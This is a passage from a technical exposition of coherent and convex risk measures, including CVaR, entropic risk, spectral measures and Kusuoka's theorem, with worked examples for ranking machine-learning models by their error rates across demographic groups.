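At ε = 0.1, model A scores 0.230, model B 0.250 and model C 0.223, so C comes first. It did not come first under the mean, the quantile, the average of the worst two groups or the maximum. C stays first for every ε between about 0.06 and 0.31.

All these sets contain p. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, note that a score never falls below the mean exactly when the set contains p. If every actual probability is positive, including p also ensures that a loss in one scenario, with zero loss in all the others, gets a positive score. Delbaen calls measures that always give such a loss a positive score "relevant". A coherent measure may not be relevant, since the axioms allow a set Q in which every weighting gives the same scenario a weight of zero.

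### Infinitely many scenarios

A bank may want to let its loss take any value in a range, which requires infinitely many scenarios. The theorem then needs an extra condition. If we number the scenarios 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define R(L) as the upper limit of the losses L₁, L₂, L₃, …, the highest level that they keep coming back to, or close to, however far along the list we go. R satisfies all four axioms.

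Now consider a loss of 1 in the first n scenarios and 0 in the rest. Its score is 0 for every n, so a weighting q with q·M ≤ R(M) for every M must give each scenario a weight of 0. An ordinary probability is countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate scenarios add up to the probability of the whole list, so it would give the whole list a probability of 0. Only a finitely additive measure, whose weights need to add up only for finitely many pieces at a time, can give every scenario a weight of 0 and the whole list a weight of 1.

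Delbaen proves that every coherent measure of bounded losses is a worst case over finitely additive probabilities. Ordinary probabilities are enough exactly when the measure has the Fatou property. This property concerns sequences of losses that stay within fixed bounds and converge in probability to a loss L, meaning that the chance of differing from L by more than any fixed positive amount goes to zero. It requires R(L) to be at most the lower limit of the scores along the sequence. The upper-limit score lacks this property because the losses in the example each score 0, but as n grows they approach a loss of 1 in every scenario, which scores 1.

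Delbaen's result assumes a reference probability that determines which events are impossible. Föllmer and Weber point out that without one, the Fatou property is still necessary but in general no longer sufficient. The result can also fail when losses are unbounded. Gao, in *A general representation theory for risk measures*, reports that it fails on a fairly large class of Orlicz spaces, which are collections of possibly unbounded random variables with limits on how heavy their tails can be.

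None of this affects a model with finitely many groups, because finite and countable additivity are then the same thing and every coherent score has the Fatou property.

### Upper expectations, selling prices and cautious choice

Researchers in several other fields found the same theorem, in most cases before it appeared in the finance literature. The statistician Peter Huber included the finite version in his 1981 book *Robust Statistics*. He calls the worst case over a set of distributions an "upper expectation", where the set contains the distributions that might have produced the data.

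Peter Walley built a theory of imprecise probability in 1991 for people who can't commit to one exact probability for each event. Its central notion is the upper prevision, which *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020) equates with the upper expectation of a bounded quantity. For an uncertain loss, it is the lowest payment a person would accept to take on the loss. In *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2001) recognised that a capital requirement has the same meaning, and proved that Walley's theory and the theory of coherent risk measures describe the same functions.

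When we can freely add and rescale losses, Walley's coherence reduces to three conditions: positive homogeneity, subadditivity, and a score no higher than the largest possible loss. The third condition replaces both monetary axioms, translation invariance and monotonicity. It implies that a sure loss of c has a score of at most c, and a sure loss of −c has a score of at most −c. Subadditivity requires these two scores to sum to at least R(0) = 0, so the score of c must be exactly c. The third condition also implies that a position that can't lose money has a score of at most zero. For a subadditive measure, these two facts were enough to prove both axioms. Conversely, every coherent risk measure satisfies the third condition, because a loss L is never larger than its maximum.

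Walley's theory also includes a weaker standard, avoiding sure loss. A person's prices fail it if several deals, each acceptable at those prices, together lose money whatever happens. Pelessoni and Vicig show that value at risk can fail even this standard. For example, suppose there are 25 equally likely scenarios, and contract i loses 100 in scenario i and nothing otherwise. Each contract has a 4% chance of a loss, so its value at risk at 95% is 0. A person who uses value at risk as a price would take on each contract for a payment of 1. If they take on all 25, they collect 25 and pay out 100 in every scenario, a net loss of 75.

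Prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one weighting gives every deal an expected loss no higher than its price. In the example, such a weighting would have to give each scenario a weight of at most 0.01, and 25 such weights can't sum to 1. When suitable weightings exist, Walley's "natural extension" sets each deal's price to its highest expected loss over all of them. The resulting prices are coherent, and a price is lowered only where coherence requires it.

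Economists reached the theorem by studying how people make choices. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened the classical axioms of rational behaviour and showed that people who satisfy the weaker axioms rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. If utility is minus the loss, this lowest expected utility is −R(L) for a coherent R. Föllmer and Weber describe the connection in their survey.

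Fröhlich and Williamson motivate such theories with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second has an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if the drawn ball has the chosen colour. Most people prefer the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because red and black in the second urn would both have to be less than 50% likely. But someone who thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls has worst-case expected winnings of $30 on either colour, compared with $50 from the first urn.

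### Minimising a coherent score

Let L(f) be the loss vector of a model f. If R is coherent, choosing the model with the lowest score means finding

the smallest, over all models f, of the largest q·L(f) over q in Q.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over a set of probability distributions, called the ambiguity set. The theorem holds in both directions, so every ambiguity set defines a coherent score, and a developer who minimises a coherent score is solving a DRO problem even if they never write down the set.

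Different ambiguity sets can give the same score. A mixture of two weightings never gives a higher expected loss than the worse of the two, so adding mixtures to Q or removing them doesn't change R. For the maximum over four groups, four weightings are enough, each with all its weight on one group.

Fröhlich and Williamson describe the usual ambiguity set in machine learning as all distributions within some distance of the training data. A finite sample never matches its source exactly, and the people who later use a model may differ from those in the data. They call it "hallucinated ambiguity" when a developer adds such a set to a problem whose distribution is known.

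For any fixed q, minimising q·L(f) is ordinary training with some groups counted more heavily, but the worst q changes as the model does. Suppose a developer retrains model C with the fixed weights 0, 0, ½, ½. The losses of the third and fourth groups fall to 0.20, while the loss of the first group, which has zero weight, rises from 0.05 to 0.40. The weighted loss falls from 0.32 to 0.20, but the worst half of the groups now includes the first, so the CVaR is (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30. A training algorithm therefore has to keep updating the weights, or use a formula for CVaR that avoids the inner maximum.

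### Weightings as population mixes

When the scenarios are groups, a weighting q lists the group shares of a hypothetical population, and q·L is the model's average loss on that population. Model C's score of 0.32 at β = ½ is its error rate in a population split equally between the third and fourth groups. A coherent score is thus an upper limit on the model's average loss in every population whose group shares are in Q.

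The limit assumes that the group losses stay the same. If a hospital's patients from the fourth group are much older than those in the test data, the error rate within that group might be different, and no change of weights would account for this.

The error rate on mixes outside Q can also be higher than the score. If 60% of a clinic's patients belong to the fourth group, model A's error rate there is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.34, which is above its score of 0.30. The gap can be much wider for small groups. If the fourth group is 4% of the population, its cap at β = ½ is 8%, and model A's score falls to 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × 0.10 = 0.132. A clinic that serves almost only this group would still have an error rate close to 0.50.

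The caps also limit how much each person counts. The mean gives everyone equal weight. CVaR gives each member of a group at most 1/β times that weight, so at β = ½ nobody gets more than twice the weight they have in the mean.

A bank's weightings usually express uncertainty about how likely each scenario is, and later events can show that some of them were far off. But if model A is meant for one population in which each group is known to make up a quarter, its average error rate is 0.20. A developer who scores it at 0.30 has decided to give the fourth group's errors twice their usual weight, as if that group made up half the population, and no later count of the population could prove that decision right or wrong. If the model is meant for many clinics, the range of group mixes is a matter of fact, and the developer can use patient records from those clinics to choose Q.

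## What changes when risk need not scale with size?

A coherent score counts every weighting in the set Q fully and excludes all others. For four equal groups, CVaR over the worst half counts a population in which 50% of people belong to the fourth group as fully as the real one, but excludes a population in which 51% do. A convex risk measure, which need not be positively homogeneous, can make this cutoff gradual by subtracting a larger penalty from the average loss under less plausible weightings.

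According to Föllmer and Weber, several researchers proposed this relaxation independently. David Heath, one of the four researchers who proposed the coherent axioms, presented it in a lecture in 2000. Two papers followed, one by Föllmer and Schied in 2002 and the other, *Putting order in risk measures*, by Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002).

### Trading limits and expected utility

One reason for dropping homogeneity was that large positions are hard to sell. But we can include the cost of selling them in the loss and keep a coherent measure, as Acerbi and Scandolo argued for illiquid shares.

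Trading limits were a second reason to drop the requirement that risk scale with size. Suppose a bank has a position that loses 40 in one of two scenarios and gains 20 in the other, and its supervisor requires enough capital to cover the loss in the worse scenario. The bank can buy hedging contracts at no cost, and each contract pays 10 in the first scenario and loses 10 in the second. Three contracts turn the position into a certain loss of 10, so the bank needs 10 in capital instead of 40. If the bank doubles its position, six contracts would reduce the requirement to 20. But if a trading limit allows only three, the bank still loses 50 in the first scenario, so doubling the position raises the requirement from 10 to 50.

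The reply about illiquid shares works here too, because the supervisor's measure is still coherent when applied to the loss after hedging. It doesn't work for the third reason, that a supervisor may judge positions by their expected utility. Suppose the supervisor accepts a position when the average of exp(0.01 × loss) is at most 1, its value for a position that neither gains nor loses. A position that is equally likely to lose 10 or gain 20 has an average of 0.96, so it is acceptable. Ten times that position has an average of 1.43, so the supervisor rejects it. The largest multiple the supervisor accepts would lose about 48 or gain about 96, whereas a coherent measure that accepts the original position must accept every multiple of it.

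### Expected loss minus a penalty

The representation theorem for convex measures, which Föllmer and Schied prove for finitely many scenarios and then extend, adds one term to the coherent formula. R is convex exactly when there is a penalty function α, which gives each weighting q a number or +∞, such that for every loss L

R(L) = the largest value of q·L − α(q) over all weightings q.

In the hedging example, the penalty for a weighting is the largest expected gain the bank could make under that weighting by trading within the limit. Each contract has an expected gain of 10(q₁ − q₂), so the penalty is 30(q₁ − q₂) if q₁ is larger than q₂ and 0 otherwise. With all the weight on the first scenario, the penalty is 30. Subtracting it from the expected losses of 40 and 80 gives 10 and 50, the two requirements we found above.

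One direction of the proof is almost the same as in the coherent case. Subtracting a fixed α(q) from each q·L preserves monotonicity and translation invariance. Convexity follows because a mixture of two losses is evaluated at a single weighting, while each loss on its own can have a different worst weighting.

For the other direction, we start from a convex R and define

α(q) = the least upper bound of q·M over all acceptable losses M,

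which may be infinite. For any loss L, the loss L − R(L) is acceptable, so q·L − R(L) ≤ α(q). Rearranging gives q·L − α(q) ≤ R(L), so no weighting can exceed the score.

We still have to find weightings that come arbitrarily close to it. Take any number s below R(L). Then L − s is not acceptable, and since the acceptance set is convex and contains its boundary, a flat surface separates the two. That means there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and b with

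w·M ≤ b for every acceptable M, but w·(L − s) > b.

In the coherent case we could set b to zero because the acceptance set was a cone. Here b can be any number, which is why a penalty appears. No wᵢ can be negative, because an acceptable loss stays acceptable if we add a huge gain in scenario i, and a negative wᵢ would then push w·M above b. We can therefore divide the w's and b by the sum of the w's, which turns w into a weighting q. The first inequality now gives α(q) ≤ b and the second gives q·L − s > b, so q·L − α(q) > s, which completes the proof.

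This is an instance of convex duality, the principle that a convex function's value at each point is the height of the highest flat surface that lies on or below its graph. Here the slopes of each surface are a weighting, and its height at L = 0 is minus the penalty.

Several penalty functions can produce the same score R. The α in the proof is the smallest of them, because α(q) equals the least upper bound of q·M − R(M) over all losses M, acceptable or not. If another penalty function α′ gives the same R, then R(M) ≥ q·M − α′(q) for every M. Rearranging gives α′(q) ≥ q·M − R(M) for every M, so α′(q) is at least α(q).

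The coherent theorem follows quickly. If R is positively homogeneous, replacing M by tM multiplies q·M − R(M) by t. If that difference is positive for some M, it grows without limit as t increases, so α(q) is infinite. Otherwise its largest value is 0, at M = 0. So the smallest penalty α(q) is always either 0 or infinite, and Q is the set of weightings with penalty 0. A larger penalty function that gives the same R may take other values. For example, if R is the maximum loss, it doesn't change when we penalise every weighting except those that put all their weight on one scenario.

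### The entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure uses relative entropy as its penalty. The relative entropy of a weighting q with respect to the actual probabilities p is

H(q|p) = q₁ log(q₁/p₁) + … + qₙ log(qₙ/pₙ).

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For a chosen θ > 0, the penalty is H(q|p)/θ, and the score has a closed form:

R(L) = (1/θ) log(p₁ exp(θL₁) + … + pₙ exp(θLₙ)).

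To see why, let Z be the sum inside the logarithm, and let q* be the weighting with q*ᵢ = pᵢ exp(θLᵢ)/Z. Writing out the definitions shows that, for any q, the closed form exceeds q·L − H(q|p)/θ by H(q|q*)/θ, which is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. So q* is the worst weighting, and it multiplies each scenario's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss.

For model A at θ = 10, the penalty keeps the fourth group from getting all the weight. In the table, the other three groups split the rest equally.

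| Weight on the fourth group | Expected loss | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, its actual share | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.014 | 0.286 |
| 94.8%, the worst weighting | 0.479 | 0.112 | 0.367 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.139 | 0.361 |

Model A scores 0.367, compared with 0.250 for B and 0.264 for C. Doubling A's losses to 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 1.00 raises its score to 0.861, more than twice 0.367. As θ approaches 0, the penalty on every weighting other than p grows without bound, and the score approaches the mean. As θ grows, the penalties shrink to zero and the score approaches the maximum.

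Dropping homogeneity creates a problem for a bank supervisor, because subadditivity is lost too. With θ at 0.1 per million, the bank that loses 10, 10, 10 or 50 million needs 36.7 million as one firm. Two firms that each hold half of every asset need 14.5 million each, or 29.1 million in total, and a hundred equal firms together need barely more than the mean loss of 20 million. Splitting lowers the requirement without diversifying anything, since all the firms lose money at the same time. A supervisor who adopted subadditivity to remove the incentive to split therefore has a good reason to keep homogeneity as well.

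Merging independent businesses does not reduce the total entropic score either. Föllmer and Weber note that the score of a sum of independent losses is the sum of their scores. At θ = 0.01, the two independent loans of 100, each with a 4% chance of default, score 6.6 each and 13.3 together. Lending 50 to each borrower instead of 100 to one still lowers the score from 6.6 to 5.1, as convexity requires.

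### Covering a loss in advance

Utility-based shortfall risk and optimised certainty equivalents both use a convex function ℓ to penalise the part of a loss L that capital does not cover. For shortfall risk, the supervisor also picks a tolerance x₀, and the capital requirement is the smallest m for which the average of ℓ(L − m) is at most x₀.

Suppose the supervisor allows an average squared shortfall of 100, in millions squared. The bank with losses of 10, 10, 10 and 50 million then needs 30 million, because a shortfall of 20 million in one scenario out of four gives an average of 400/4 = 100. If every loss doubles, the tolerated shortfall is still 20 million, so the bank needs 80 million, more than twice as much. A fixed tolerance matters less as the position grows. An exponential ℓ with a tolerance of 1 gives the entropic measure. Föllmer and Weber report that, under mild conditions, shortfall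 risk is coherent only when ℓ equals the tolerance at zero and consists of two straight lines that meet there, with the line for losses at least as steep as the line for gains.

An optimised certainty equivalent has no tolerance. The bank pays m now, bears a cost ℓ for the rest, and chooses the m that makes the total smallest:

R(L) = the smallest value of m + (average of ℓ(L − m)) over all m.

If ℓ is the uncovered loss divided by β, and 0 for a surplus, the score is CVaR with tail fraction β. If ℓ(x) = (exp(θx) − 1)/θ, it is the entropic measure. When ℓ never decreases, the score is a convex risk measure whose penalty is a divergence, which is an average of some convex function of the ratios qᵢ/pᵢ. For CVaR, that function is 0 for ratios up to 1/β and infinite above that, which gives the same cap on the weights as before.

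Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced this family in 1986, but *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) was the first to derive it from axioms. Its new axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation, concerns two institutions that must take on losses X and Y and toss a coin to decide who gets which. Before the toss, they can agree that whoever gets X will pay an amount a to whoever gets Y. The axiom requires that the best choice of a brings each institution's score down to the average of R(X) and R(Y). If X is a certain loss of 0 and Y a certain loss of 100, a payment of 50 does this, because both institutions then lose 50 for sure.

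Optimised certainty equivalents satisfy the axiom because a payment between the institutions can make the two advance amounts equal. If the best advance payment is 10 for X and 30 for Y, setting a = 10 means each institution pays 20 in advance. The uncovered part is then X − 10 or Y − 30, as it would be without the coin. The average of two CVaRs with different tail fractions can fail the axiom, because each CVaR may require a different payment between the institutions.

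Fair-Coin Compensation characterises the family when combined with two familiar conditions, that a certain loss of c scores c and that spreading a loss out around the same mean never lowers its score. This family includes the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which is not monotone, so Blier-Wong and colleagues add monotonicity to get the convex measures. They show that also adding positive homogeneity leaves only mixtures of the mean and CVaR. Adding Fair-Coin Independence instead, under which mixing two losses with the same third loss by a coin toss never changes their ranking, leaves only the mean and the entropic measures. The mean is the only measure in this family that satisfies both axioms.

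The proofs assume that a loss can have any bounded distribution. Four groups with fixed shares allow far fewer distributions, so these results don't show that the same scores are the only candidates for groups.

### Caution that depends on the stakes

Two economic theories of choice correspond to coherent and convex risk measures. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, cautious people rank options by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini described "variational preferences", under which people rank options by the lowest value, over distributions, of expected utility plus a penalty. If utility is minus the loss, this lowest value equals −R(L) for a convex risk measure R.

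Föllmer and Weber explain that the two theories differ in one axiom. Under the stronger version, someone who prefers X to Y still does after both are mixed with the same certain outcome, in any proportion. The weaker version only requires the ranking of the two mixtures to stay the same when the certain outcome changes and the proportion is fixed. Mixing an option with a certain utility of zero scales down its stakes, so the stronger axiom plays the same role as homogeneity.

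Ellsberg's second urn, with its unknown mix of red and black balls, shows the difference. Someone who considers anything from 30 to 70 red balls possible values a $100 bet on red at $30 and a $10 bet at $3. Both values are 40% lower than for the same bet on the urn known to hold 50 red balls. Now suppose someone allows every share r of red balls, but with a penalty of 500(r − ½)² dollars. The $100 bet is then worth $45, 10% less than on the known urn, and the $10 bet is worth $4.95, only 1% less. Such a person is cautious about large bets and nearly indifferent between the urns for small ones, which seems at least as reasonable as a constant percentage discount.

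### The unit of loss

Groups have no trading limits or illiquid shares, so only the third reason for dropping homogeneity, which is based on utility, could apply to them. For example, a developer might think that an error rate of 0.50 is more than twice as bad for a group as a rate of 0.25. But without homogeneity, the ranking of models can depend on the unit of loss.

Suppose a developer measures error rates in percent and sets θ to 0.1. Models A, B and C score 36.7, 25.0 and 26.4, so B is best. A colleague enters the same error rates as fractions and keeps θ at 0.1. The scores are now 0.202, 0.250 and 0.211, so A is best and B is worst. With a coherent score, changing the unit would have divided all three scores by 100 without changing their order.

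| θ, with losses as fractions | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.250 | 0.211 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.250 | 0.223 | C, A, B |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.250 | 0.241 | C, B, A |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 0.264 | B, C, A |

The remedy is to treat θ as having its own unit, and to divide it by 100 whenever the losses are multiplied by 100. For two groups of equal size, the ratio of their weights is exp(θ × the difference between their losses). At θ = 10, the worse-off group gets 2.7 times the other's weight if the gap is 0.1, and 55 times if the gap is 0.4. A developer can therefore choose θ by deciding how much more weight the worse-off group should get for a given gap. This is easier for error rates than for a loss such as squared error, where few people have a sense of what a gap of 0.1 means.

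Limiting relative entropy instead of penalising it avoids the problem. *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that outlines organs and treatment areas in medical images. Within each patient group, it trains on the worst expected loss over every weighting of the patients that has relative entropy at most ρ. These weightings form a set Q, so the score is coherent. For small ρ, the score is close to the mean plus √(2ρ) times the standard deviation. For small θ, the entropic score is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. Doubling every loss doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. With ρ = 1.124 for model A's groups, the worst weighting is the same as at θ = 10 and the score is 0.479. When A's losses double, the score doubles to 0.958.

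### Tilted training

Machine learning researchers use the entropic measure under the name tilted empirical risk minimisation, where "empirical risk" means the average loss on the training data. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) writes t for θ and also allows negative values. A positive t gives high losses more weight, and a negative t gives them less. Negative values help when the highest losses come from corrupted data, but the score is then no longer convex in the losses, so the theory of convex risk measures doesn't cover it. The paper also proves that, for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, raising t slightly above zero lowers the variance of the losses in the trained model.

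We can tilt the losses of individual people or groups. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) gives a group version that averages exp(t × group loss) over the groups, counting each group equally whatever its size. Suppose model A's fourth group is only 4% of the population and the others are 32% each. At t = 10, counting the groups equally still gives A a score of 0.367, while weighting them by population share gives 0.215, with 69% of the weight on the fourth group. CVaR over the worst half would cap that group's weight at 8%. The entropic measure has no such cap, so a small group can dominate the score if its loss is high enough.

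The original paper, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), also describes a hierarchical version with one tilt within groups and another across them. Developers can use a negative tilt within groups to play down corrupted examples and a positive tilt across groups to protect the worst-off groups. Tilting has no effect on a single loss, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel out. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) therefore adapts the method to models that learn from one example at a time.

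The entropic score also puts less emphasis on the worst-off group as all of a model's losses shrink in proportion. At θ = 10, model A's fourth group has 95% of the weight. If further training halves every group's loss, that weight falls to 71%. If the losses fall to a tenth of their original values, it falls to 33%, not far above the group's 25% share, even though the group's error rate is still five times that of the others. With CVaR over the worst half, the group would have kept half the weight throughout. The absolute gap between groups has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.04, so the entropic score suits a developer who cares about that gap, but not one who cares about the ratio.

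## Which functionals satisfy the axioms?

Every set of weightings gives a coherent score, so a huge range of scores satisfies the axioms. In practice, most people use CVaR or a score built from it. Royset describes CVaR's central role in operations research, engineering and statistics as well as in finance, and lists at least five names for it. One of them, "superquantile", was meant to free the idea from financial vocabulary.

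### The worst 40% of three groups

Suppose three groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and we want the CVaR with tail fraction β = 0.4. The worst-off group fills only half of the tail. The rest has to come from the second group, which is larger than the space left, so only 0.2 of its 0.3 counts:

CVaR = (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.30.

If several groups tie at the boundary of the tail, it doesn't matter which of them fills the remaining space, because they all have the same loss.

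Two simpler definitions of CVaR give different answers. The 60% quantile of the loss is 0.2. The average loss over everyone whose group loss is at least 0.2 is 0.28, and the average over everyone whose group loss is above 0.2 is 0.40. According to *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, CVaR is a weighted average of the quantile and the average strictly above it. Here the weights are equal, which again gives 0.30. Neither the quantile nor the average strictly above it is coherent.

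The simpler averages can also jump when group sizes change slightly. If the worst-off group grows from 39.9% to 40.1% of the population while the second group stays at 30%, the average over everyone at or above the quantile jumps from 0.314 to 0.400, because the whole second group drops out of it. CVaR only rises from 0.3995 to 0.4000.

Royset recommends telling practitioners that CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, because "worst" is "sufficiently ambiguous to provide cover for the mathematician".

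### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

To compute CVaR from its definition, we need to know which groups are worst off, and this changes as a model learns. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, instead search for a single number t:

CVaR(L) = the smallest value of t + (1/β) Σ pᵢ max(Lᵢ − t, 0) over all t,

where Σ adds up the terms for all the groups. This is the optimised certainty equivalent in which t is the advance payment and each unit of uncovered loss costs 1/β. For the three groups, it gives

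| t | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.400 |

and the smallest value is 0.30, as before.

To prove the formula, let q be any weighting that CVaR allows, so that qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/β for every group. Then for any t,

q·L = t + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − t) ≤ t + Σ qᵢ max(Lᵢ − t, 0) ≤ t + (1/β) Σ pᵢ max(Lᵢ − t, 0).

The first step holds because the weights sum to 1. The second drops the negative terms, and the third raises every weight to its cap. So no t gives a value below CVaR.

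Now let q be the worst weighting, and let t be the loss of the last group to receive weight, which is 0.2 in the example. Groups with losses below t have zero weight, so dropping their terms changes nothing. Groups with losses above t have their full caps, and groups with a loss of exactly t contribute zero whatever their weight. Both inequalities therefore become equalities, and this t gives exactly CVaR.

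The best t is the (1 − β)-quantile, so the calculation also gives the value at risk. There can be more than one best t. At β = 0.5, for example, the second and third groups make up exactly the worst-off half of the population, and every t from 0.1 to 0.2 gives the same result, 0.28. Royset recounts that the first proof covered only continuous distributions. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* deals with discrete losses, which include all group losses.

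### Weights that depend on rank

CVaR gives equal weight to everyone in the tail and no weight to anyone outside it. A spectral risk measure can instead increase the weight gradually from the best-off to the worst-off. Carlo Acerbi named these measures and proposed their use in finance in 2002, but Fröhlich and Williamson list several others who arrived at the same family for different reasons, from Menahem Yaari in 1987 to Lara Buchak in 2013.

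When groups have unequal shares of the population, we can describe the weights with a function g, where g(s) is the total weight on the worst-off fraction s. The function has g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and it must be concave, so that each slice of the population gets no more weight than an equally large slice that is worse off. The mean has g(s) = s, and CVaR has g(s) = min(s/β, 1).

Another choice is g(s) = 1 − (1 − s)². If we pick two people at random, the score for this g is the expected value of the higher of their group losses. Föllmer and Weber describe the same measure for portfolios, as the expected maximum of several independent copies of a loss. In the example, the worst-off 20% of people get a weight of 0.36 and the worst-off 50% get 0.75, so the three groups have weights of 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36, and the score is 0.247.

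We can also calculate a spectral measure as an area, known as a Choquet integral. For losses that are never negative,

R(L) = ∫ g(share of people with a loss above x) dx, from x = 0 upwards.

For CVaR at β = 0.4, the share above x is 1 until x reaches 0.1, then 0.5 until 0.2, then 0.2 until 0.4. The function g turns these shares into 1, 1 and 0.5, so the area is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.30. Value at risk has the same form, but its g jumps from 0 to 1, so g isn't concave and value at risk isn't subadditive.

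Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions. It is coherent because averaging preserves all four axioms. For four equal groups, the two-person score is 12.5% of the maximum, plus 25% of the average over the worst two groups, 37.5% of the average over the worst three and 25% of the mean. The score is 0.275 for model A, 0.250 for model B and 0.274 for model C.

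Spectral measures are also additive for losses that rise and fall together. Two losses L and M are comonotonic if no group has a higher L but a lower M than another group. The groups can then be ranked in the same order for L, M and L + M, so each group gets the same weight in all three, and R(L + M) = R(L) + R(M). A bank therefore gets no diversification discount for combining two positions that can never offset each other.

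### Other coherent scores

The mean plus two standard deviations failed monotonicity. One way to repair it is to count only losses above the mean, and to limit the multiple c to at most 1:

R(L) = mean + c × the average of max(L − mean, 0).

The added term is the upper semideviation. If c were larger than 1, lowering the loss of a small, well-off group could raise the score, because the mean would fall and the other groups would exceed it by more. In the example, the mean is 0.19 and the average excess is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.045, so the score at c = 1 is 0.235.

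Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, write this score as the largest value, over all κ between 0 and 1, of

(1 − cκ) × mean + cκ × CVaR with tail fraction κ.

The largest value occurs when κ is the fraction of people above the mean, here 0.5. Since κ depends on the losses, the score is not spectral, and it can give a discount even when the losses being added don't offset each other. Suppose three equal groups have false-alarm rates of 0, 0 and 0.3, and missed-case rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.3, all as fractions of all predictions. At c = 1, the two kinds of error score 0.167 and 0.267, which add up to 0.433, but the total error rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 score 0.400.

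An expectile is the point at which losses above and below it balance, after we count those above r times. It is the number e for which

r × the average of max(L − e, 0) = the average of max(e − L, 0).

The expectile with r = 1 is the mean, and Föllmer and Weber note that expectiles are coherent whenever r ≥ 1. In the example, the expectile with r = 4 is 0.269. An expectile is the largest weighted mean loss over all weightings in which nobody counts more than r times as much as anybody else. To see why, suppose everyone's weight, relative to their weight in the mean, lies between m and rm. The expected value of L − e is then at most rm times the average excess minus m times the average shortfall, which is zero by the definition of e. Giving weight rm to everyone above e and m to everyone else attains this bound. An expectile therefore gives some weight to the best-off groups, while CVaR ignores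 them unless they enter the tail.

Entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, is the worst case over every weighting whose relative entropy H(q|p) is at most log(1/β). Every weighting that CVaR allows meets this limit, because qᵢ/pᵢ ≤ 1/β means the average of log(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most log(1/β). So entropic value at risk is never lower than CVaR at the same β.

| Score | Weights for losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Value |
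|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.190 |
| Mean plus upper semideviation, c = 1 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.235 |
| Higher loss of two random people | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.247 |
| Expectile, r = 4 | 0.31, 0.19, 0.50 | 0.269 |
| CVaR, β = 0.4 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.300 |
| Entropic value at risk, β = 0.4 | 0.06, 0.12, 0.82 | 0.358 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 |

### Kusuoka's theorem

All the scores in the table depend only on how many people have each loss, not on which groups they belong to. This property is called law invariance, and it doesn't follow from coherence. For example, a score that always gives the first group 90% of the weight is coherent but not law invariant.

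Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a coherent measure with the Fatou property is law-invariant exactly when it is the largest value over some set of mixtures of CVaRs, where a mixture is a weighted average of CVaRs with different tail fractions. If the measure is also additive for comonotonic losses, a single mixture is enough, so the measure is spectral. Föllmer and Weber add that law-invariant convex measures have the same form with a penalty for each mixture, and that law invariance already guarantees the Fatou property.

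The theorem assumes a probability space without atoms, in which we can split any event into parts of any smaller probability. Each group is an atom, because it has a single loss and we can't split it. Pichler and Shapiro show that the theorem still holds for finitely many groups of equal size.

Let Q be the set of all weightings q with q·M ≤ R(M) for every M. Swapping the losses of two equal groups doesn't change R, so if q belongs to Q, every reordering of q does too. For a given L, the worst reordering puts the largest weight on the largest loss, the second largest weight on the second largest loss, and so on. R(L) is therefore the largest of a set of rank-weighted averages, w₁ × the worst loss + w₂ × the second worst + …, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ. Each of these averages is a mixture of CVaRs in which the average over the worst k groups has weight k(wₖ − wₖ₊₁), with wₙ₊₁ = 0.

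The choice of score therefore makes no difference when one model's average loss over its worst k groups is no higher than another's for every k. Every law-invariant coherent score then ranks the first model at least as well as the second.

| Average over the worst | 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
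| C | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Every pair of models changes order somewhere in this table, so the ranking of each pair depends on the score.

### Groups of unequal size

Now suppose there are two groups with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If 60% of people have a loss of 0.1 and 40% have a loss of 0.9, the larger group must be the one with the loss of 0.1. Different loss vectors always have different distributions in this case, so law invariance doesn't rule out any functionals.

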